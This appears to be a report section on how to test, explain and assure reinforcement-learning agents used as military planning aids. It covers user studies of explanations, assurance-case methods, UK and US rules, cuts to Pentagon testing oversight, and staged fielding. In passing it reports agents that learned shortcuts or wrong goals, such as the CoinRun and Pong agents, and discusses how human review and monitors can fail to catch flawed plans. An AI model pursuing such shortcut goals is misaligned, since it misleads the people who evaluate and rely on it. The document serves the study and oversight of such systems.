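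### Which explanations help people find faults

A saliency map highlights the parts of an observation that most influenced an action. A policy summary shows a few short clips chosen to represent how an agent behaves. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the situation that would have led the agent to act differently. In a causal test, someone makes such a change and reruns the agent.

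In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations reveal an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each rewarded for something different: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. One hundred people recruited online then saw explanations of single decisions and picked the agent's goal from the four. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

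| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Clip of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 60.3% |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Written description of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% |

When participants saw saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, they most often thought that the agent trying to die was collecting dots. The reward forecast helped mainly with that agent, the only one whose rewards were negative. Participants were almost as confident in the written descriptions as in the clips (3.25 against 3.48 out of 5), although they were right about half as often with the descriptions.

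Each person answered only four questions per method, and some found the instructions confusing. No group simply watched the agents play, so the study does not show that a carefully selected clip is better than an ordinary recording. It still gives good reason to ignore users' own ratings when choosing an explanation tool. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) sensibly measures whether people can identify the cause of a failure separately from how much they trust the agent.

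The evidence for counterfactual images and policy summaries is no stronger. Towers and colleagues report that earlier experiments with both also found poor performance alongside high confidence. Summaries have another weakness when a program chooses the clips using the agent's own estimates. *xSRL* (2024), for example, explained the situations with the highest estimated risk. KataGo rated its position as almost certainly won until shortly before it lost, so a summary built on its estimates could have left out the mistake that lost the game. Adding clips from failed tests and randomly chosen clips would reduce this problem.

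Causal tests have the best record of exposing faults. Moving the coin revealed the CoinRun agent's real goal, and freezing the opponent's paddle exposed a shortcut that saliency maps of the Pong agent had missed. An officer who believes that an agent goes north to strike Red's artillery could move the artillery south and run the battle again. If the agent still goes north, the explanation was wrong. But the researchers who found these faults already suspected them, and staff officers would need to think of the right thing to change.

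### CSET's advice to commanders

Probasco and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), make five recommendations to commanders who use AI decision support:

- Set criteria for when and where staff may use the system, and withdraw it if conditions change in ways that affect its performance.
- Train operators and have them qualify, with examinations for those whose systems support lethal decisions.
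- Certify the unit as well as the individuals, and repeat this often. Keep logs and share performance data with analysts and testers.
- Appoint a responsible AI officer, similar to a unit's safety officer.
- Record incidents and harms in a central repository, and consider publishing some of them.

The first recommendation has a precedent in the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, which fires by itself only when its crew has enabled that setting under strict conditions. The recommendations rest on analysis and comparison with existing safety programmes, not on trials comparing units with and without the recommended measures. Certification could supply some of the missing evidence if examiners mixed flawed plans with sound but unusual ones and counted how many of each the staff rejected. They would need many of both, because a staff that caught 15 of 20 flawed plans could have a true detection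 rate anywhere from about 51 to 91 per cent.

### Decision aids in working control rooms

Power-grid operators also have to choose actions under time pressure. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), GridOptions is one of the first AI-based decision aids deployed in a control room. It suggests actions and leaves the operators in full control. The paper recommends introducing such tools gradually so that operators can learn how far to trust them. A trial would still have to measure how often operators catch bad suggestions, because having full control does not ensure that they will.

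Military use is moving faster. Users of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to support targeting, also have to review machine output quickly, although the system is not a reinforcement learning planner. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven in 2022 did work that had required 2,000 in 2003. It proposes similar tools for planning air operations. Assigning aircraft to missions might then take a few hours, including human review, instead of 12 to 18.

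Tools like these can weaken human review. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may stop cross-checking information because they assume the software has already done it. The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 measures how much work the team completed, but not how many errors it caught.

### When human approval is enough

In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper defended the US military's use of AI by saying that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. There is a serious case for relying on human approval, because a person may know the commander's intent, notice a fact missing from the agent's observations, or refuse an order that the reward did not rule out. Most cadets kept to their own judgement when the AI was wrong.

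But approval improves the plans that go forward only if reviewers reject flawed plans more often than sound ones. Suppose an agent produces 100 plans, of which 10 are flawed:

| Flawed plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Flawed share of approved plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10% |
| 25% | None | 7.7% |
| 25% | 25% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 1.2% |

The reviewers in the third row reject a quarter of the agent's advice, whether or not it is sound. They look vigilant but add no more safety than using the agent less would. Frequent false alarms from a monitor could lead a staff to reject advice in the same indiscriminate way.

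To do as well as the last row, a staff first needs something independent to check the plan against. An officer with a map can reliably see that a plan fires into a protected area, but cannot tell by reading it whether the northern route would defeat an enemy who departs from the script. Rerunning the plan in the simulator the agent was trained in would repeat that simulator's errors. Approval is therefore a real safeguard against firing into a protected area, but a weak one against choosing a route that would fail against such an enemy.

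Time matters almost as much. Participants in the after-action experiment spent at least 10 minutes on each decision and still missed most of the faults. At 10 minutes each, reviewing all 300 decisions in one Tiger Claw battle would take 50 hours, ten times as long as the battle. In *The Pentagon wants ‘decision advantage.’ Is that enough?*, Oliverio (2026) reports that Pentagon leaders increasingly argue that the side that senses, decides and acts faster will win. Reviewers also need a workable alternative and the authority to choose it. If the only other option is to have no plan when the deadline arrives, they will be under strong pressure to approve the agent's advice.

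Staff can do much of the slow review before an operation by studying the agent's behaviour across many simulated battles and recording the conditions in which its plans worked. During the operation, the officer on duty could then ask the narrower question of whether the current situation resembles those the staff examined. If it does not, a quick approval should not count as a review.

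## Assurance cases, official rules and staged fielding

A commander deciding whether to field a planner needs evidence about it as well as officers willing to review its plans. The evidence includes failure rates, proofs, alarm statistics and exercise results, which nobody can simply add together. An assurance case organizes this evidence into an argument. The case starts with a claim about a particular use, divides that claim into smaller ones, and lists the evidence for each, the assumptions behind that evidence and the remaining doubts.

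Passing 29,956 simulated battles is enough to support the claim that a planner fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000, but only if the simulator resembles the coming operation. If engineers see a one-in-ten chance that the simulator gets something important wrong, another million simulated battles will not reduce that doubt, though a field exercise might.

Doubts about supporting claims also add up. If a top claim depends on four smaller ones, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is about 81 per cent if they are independent and could be as low as 80 per cent if they are not.

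### AMLAS-RL and its simulated vehicle

AMLAS is a method for building assurance cases for networks that learn from labelled data. At the University of York, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. It has six stages, each of which supplies part of the argument:

1. **Scoping.** Describe the system and its operating conditions, and decide which safety requirements the agent must meet.
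2. **Requirements.** Put them in terms the engineers can use, and mark any that conflict with the agent's main goal.
3. **Data.** Write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. An independent team writes the last one, and the developers do not see it.
4. **Learning.** Design the reward, train the agent, run the internal tests and log the design choices.
5. **Verification.** The independent team carries out its plan.
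6. **Deployment.** Test the agent inside the complete system, and record the sequence of events behind each error.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The third stage differs most from the original method, AMLAS, in which the team checks whether a dataset is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. A reinforcement learning agent has no fixed dataset, so the team has to check instead whether the simulator behaves like the real environment and whether training takes the agent through enough of the situations it will meet.

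Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in zones that could damage its cargo.

| Test | Missions | Reached goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | | At least 60% | No more than 20 per mission | At most 10% |
| Developers' internal test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
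| Independent test, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Independent test, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 5,000 recorded | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed two requirements when it started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, but passed every other test. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to the third stage. The independent team found the weakness because it chose a hard starting position that the developers had not tested separately. Model checking did not reveal the weakness because the probabilities it used came from missions with random starting positions.

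The passing results are weaker evidence than they appear. With 1,000 missions, a result of 60.2 per cent has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60. The 57.6 per cent near the obstacle may also have fallen below 60 by chance. The unsafe-zone requirement applies to every mission, but the table gives averages, and many missions could exceed 20 steps even though the average is 15.9.

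The printed formulas for the model checker also swap two outcome codes. The paper uses code 2 for a collision and code 3 for reaching the goal, but its formulas require code 2 in at least 60 per cent of missions and code 3 in at most 10 per cent. A vehicle that usually crashed and rarely reached the goal would satisfy them. The reported results suggest that the calculation used the right codes. Still, an assurance case can look complete even when one of its requirements is reversed, so someone has to check the formulas as well as the results.

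### The Army-funded qualification process

The US Army has funded a similar process for armaments. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) sets out seven steps: requirements; the algorithm and simulator; rewards and safety requirements; training; evaluation; comparison and qualification; and integration and use. Developers repeat the middle steps for each candidate algorithm, and experience in use leads to new requirements.

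The process includes a hazard analysis called RL-STPA, which Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues describe in full in *RL-STPA* (2026). The original STPA, developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that lead to them, then examine each control action. An action can cause harm if the controller omits it, takes it in the wrong situation, mistimes it, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For example, a planner ordering artillery barrages could cause harm if it never orders a barrage that is needed, aims one at a protected area, starts one before the scouts have withdrawn, or ends one before the assault reaches the objective.

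STPA normally needs a diagram of the controller's parts, which is not available for a neural network. RL-STPA instead divides the mission into phases and tests the whole agent in each one, while varying conditions such as wind, sensor noise and delay. In Tiger Claw, testers could examine the approach, the river crossing and the seizure of the objectives separately. They would need realistic starting positions for each phase, including the bad positions that earlier mistakes produce.

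The test case was a simulated delivery drone trained for 20 million steps. The table shows how often it got past an obstacle. The last column assumes 20 runs at each wind level, which is the number the researchers report for the flights they plotted.

| Wind, metres per second | Success | Plausible true rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 2.25 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 4.5 | 95% | 75–100% |
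| 9 | 55% | 32–77% |
| 18 | 40% | 19–64% |

The drop at 9 metres per second is too large to blame on chance, and it gives engineers something specific to fix. But twenty runs are too few to support the paper's claim that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, against obstacles like those in training. Even without wind, the drone broke its safety requirement of staying at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, yet the 2025 briefing lists that condition as "minimum separation maintained".

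According to the briefing, adding wind to training raised success from 55 to 95 per cent. It does not give the number of runs, but if there were 20 before and 20 after, the improvement is unlikely to be luck, although the true success rate after retraining could still be as low as 75 per cent. The 2026 paper leaves the retraining results for future work but describes the changes. The researchers trained the drone for 3 million steps at each wind level and added a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, so the improvement may be partly due to the penalty or the extra training. The drone was also tested in the same wind it had trained in. The result therefore shows that the developers repaired a known weakness, but it is little evidence of how the drone would handle gusts, rain or other conditions they had not added to training.

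Hazard analysis takes a lot of expert time. For *From Silos to Systems* (2024), three analysts met every two weeks from February to August 2023 to complete two STPA analyses of reinforcement learning for insulin injection. It is also unclear which version of STPA works best. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), Qi, Dong and colleagues found many adaptations for learned systems but little evidence on how well they generalise. In their own version, analysts also look for hazards in how developers collect data and build the model, which for a planner would include the choice of reward.

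### An assurance case for a planning adviser

A top claim for a brigade planner could be: "When planning river crossings within the approved conditions, staff who use this version of the planner approve no more seriously flawed plans than staff who work without it." The claim specifies a task, a version and a comparison, and it covers the staff as well as the network. Four smaller claims could support it.

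| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Plans obey the listed prohibitions | A verified filter; proofs about single decisions | The list and the map are current |
| Serious flaws are rare in the approved conditions | Random runs, held-out scenarios, newly trained opponents | The simulator and its enemy are realistic |
| The system warns staff or withholds plans outside those conditions | Monitor tests with planted faults and false-alarm counts | Real departures resemble the planted ones |
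| Staff catch enough of the flaws that remain, and can plan without the tool | Exercises that mix flawed and sound plans | Staff behave the same way under operational pressure |

The second row is the weakest. All its evidence comes from the simulator, so all of it can be wrong for the same reason, and nobody can list everything an enemy might do. The simulator probably also supplied the faults for the third row and the plans for the fourth. A second simulator, built by another team, would help with errors in terrain and movement. The best available substitute for real enemy behaviour is a live exercise against officers who can act freely and have had time to study the planner.

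The team should also write down what would defeat the argument. Suppose the opposing officers in an exercise beat three of the planner's first five plans with the same trick. The second sub-claim is then false for those conditions, however many simulated victories the planner has. The team can retrain the agent or narrow the approved conditions, but it should not average the defeats into the earlier successes.

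### What official rules require

Britain has the more directly relevant rule. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, explicitly covers reinforcement learning in command and control, as well as AI that develops courses of action. Its mandatory requirements include:

- a hazard analysis of the use of AI;
- separate data for training, testing and independent verification;
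- tests across the intended operating conditions, including edge cases, and evidence of safe behaviour outside them;
- tests of both old and new behaviour after an update;
- monitoring of performance and of the operating environment during use.

The rule also states that the uncertainty will be too great in some applications, where AI "must not be adopted". For other applications, it suggests a useful standard. When AI takes over a task such as route planning, its developers may argue that the risk is no greater than when people did it. Making that argument for an AI brigade planner requires a failure rate for human staffs, which few headquarters have measured.

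JSP 936's requirements for testing suit reinforcement learning reasonably well, but those for training suit it less well. It requires data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, the same four properties that AMLAS uses, but describes them in terms of collected and labelled examples. It sets no specific requirements for a reward function, which may be the source of a planner's faults. AMLAS-RL could fill much of this gap. The UK Ministry of Defence calls the document an "aiming point" because many supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot comply may assess the extra risk and plan how to comply later, so a project that claims to follow JSP 936 should list its exceptions.

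In the United States, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and realistic tests against adaptive opponents. These are good requirements for a planner too, but a tool that only recommends a route to a staff is not a weapon system, so the directive would not normally cover it. The directive could apply if someone connected the tool's output to weapons. Even for weapons, the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

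In December 2024 the Pentagon's operational testing office issued more detailed guidance, DoD Manual 5000.101, on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The office lost most of its staff within six months of issuing it.

Civil aviation has the longest experience of certifying software, but its first rules for machine learning largely leave out reinforcement learning agents. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers networks that learn from labelled or unlabelled data, and leaves reinforcement learning to a later edition. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap of the same year distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. A planner with frozen weights is a learned system and is much easier to approve.

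### Changes in US oversight in 2025 and 2026

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its reorganisation. Members of Congress later wrote to Hegseth that the office's authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30 and that it had lost its contractor support (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They oppose the cuts, but they took these figures from an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress.

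According to the letter, the number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a similar number of removals, 90, but gives 173 as the total before them. Some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole decline. The remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes, some in fields they did not know well.

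The office's coverage is lowest for rapid acquisition. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026. It would probably not review a planning tool bought this way. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raises the question of whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

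Outsiders can also see less of the results. By 31 July 2026 the office had taken its unclassified annual reports off its website. The Pentagon called this a security measure, but in mid-August POGO, a watchdog group, found the files still on the site, with no links to them, and republished them.

In 2025 the Pentagon moved its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had reported to the deputy secretary, into its research and engineering branch. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* quotes critics who saw the move as a sign that AI was no longer a priority. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move let the office work much more quickly. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports,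 based on another GAO review, that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

The weapons directive is also due to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by early September. The stated aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Gallego. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. It argued for tighter definitions because some weapons that can act fully autonomously are classed as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Developers should check for a revision before relying on the 2023 text. Senators Coons and Reed proposed putting review and verification requirements into law in their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense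 Act of 2026*.

### Fielding in stages

Fielding could begin with narrow tasks, as RAND advises, and then proceed through stages that each test an assumption the previous stage could not.

1. **Replay.** The planner receives records from past exercises. Engineers check whether real reports look like the simulated ones, and how often the monitor raises an alarm.
2. **Shadow use.** The planner runs during live exercises. Evaluators see its plans, but no unit acts on them, and staff finish their own plan before anyone compares the two.
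3. **Use in exercises.** Staff may adopt the advice against a free-thinking opponent.
4. **Limited operations.** Staff use the planner for one approved task, with a fallback plan ready.

At every stage, the headquarters should record the inputs, the network's version, the proposed plan, the staff's decision and the result. Engineers need the inputs to replay a failure and the version to tell which network caused it.

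Shadow use is safe and cheap, but it cannot show whether an unused plan would have worked. It is mainly useful for exposing mismatches between the simulator and real headquarters, such as reports that arrive an hour late. Exercises test the plans themselves, but only a small number of them. Even if twenty exercises revealed no serious flaw, about one plan in seven could still have one.

Each update to the network needs new approval. Repeating the simulated battles may take only days, but repeating the exercises with opposing officers may take months. An organisation that wants monthly updates therefore has to decide beforehand which tests it will repeat each time. If it reuses the old exercise results, it is assuming that the new network makes the same kinds of plan as the old one. The team can test this by running both networks on the recorded inputs.

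### Learned agents in real fighter aircraft

Two flight programmes show that agents trained largely in simulation can work in real aircraft. In December 2022, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began flying AI agents in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that experimental software can control. The test team reported some differences from the simulations but no major problems. By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights and flown mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA reported that the safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights. Engineers made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software between flights, so the results do not give a failure rate for any one version.

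In Sweden, Saab and the defence company Helsing flew Helsing's agent, Centaur, in a Gripen E fighter three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. With a pilot on board throughout, the agent manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated combat beyond visual range and advised the pilot when to fire. On the third flight its opponent was a real Gripen D. The three successful flights show that an agent can be transferred to a real aircraft, but alone they are compatible with a failure rate of more than 60 per cent.

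Both programmes followed the staged approach, moving from simulation to flights without opponents and then to flights against real ones. They also had advantages that a brigade planner lacks. Engineers understand the physics of flight well enough to build accurate simulators, an engagement lasts minutes, and a safety pilot can take control at once. In a ground battle, the main uncertainty is how thousands of people will behave, and no one can immediately correct a plan's error after an armour company has crossed to the wrong side of a river.

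### Speed of adoption and depth of testing

Supporters of faster adoption argue that slow approval leaves troops using older tools while opponents improve theirs. They add that a system kept in the laboratory never encounters the late reports and odd terrain that would reveal its faults. The British ministry takes testing seriously but wants its teams to "learn by doing" as well. Hegseth's memo also projected savings of $300 million a year from cutting duplicated or unnecessary work in the testing office.

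The opposing argument is that moving quickly leaves faults in place but undetected. According to Breaking Defense, testing office staff told GAO that the job cuts and the resulting loss of expertise increased the risk of delivering weapons with undocumented shortfalls. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect its forces and allies if the new directive compressed testing. The members of Congress who wrote about the testing office said that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the cuts.

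Much of the disagreement depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone would notice it. For a planner in shadow use, the harm is low and the data are valuable, so waiting long for complete evidence makes little sense. Once units act on its advice, a flaw can kill people, and a lucky victory can hide it. The organisation then learns from early use only if it keeps records and has people who are free to report bad results.

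Cutting independent testers is a poor way to gain speed. In the AMLAS-RL study, the agent passed its developers' own tests, but a separate team found a problem using 250 short simulated missions. Training often takes longer than testing, and cutting testers does not shorten it. Automating routine tests and involving independent testers from the start would save time while keeping their checks.

Pressure for speed is growing. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2 December 2026) reported on plans for a new command that Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier. If the command adopts learned planners, its early decisions about who tests them and who may stop their use will matter more than how soon it gets the first one.
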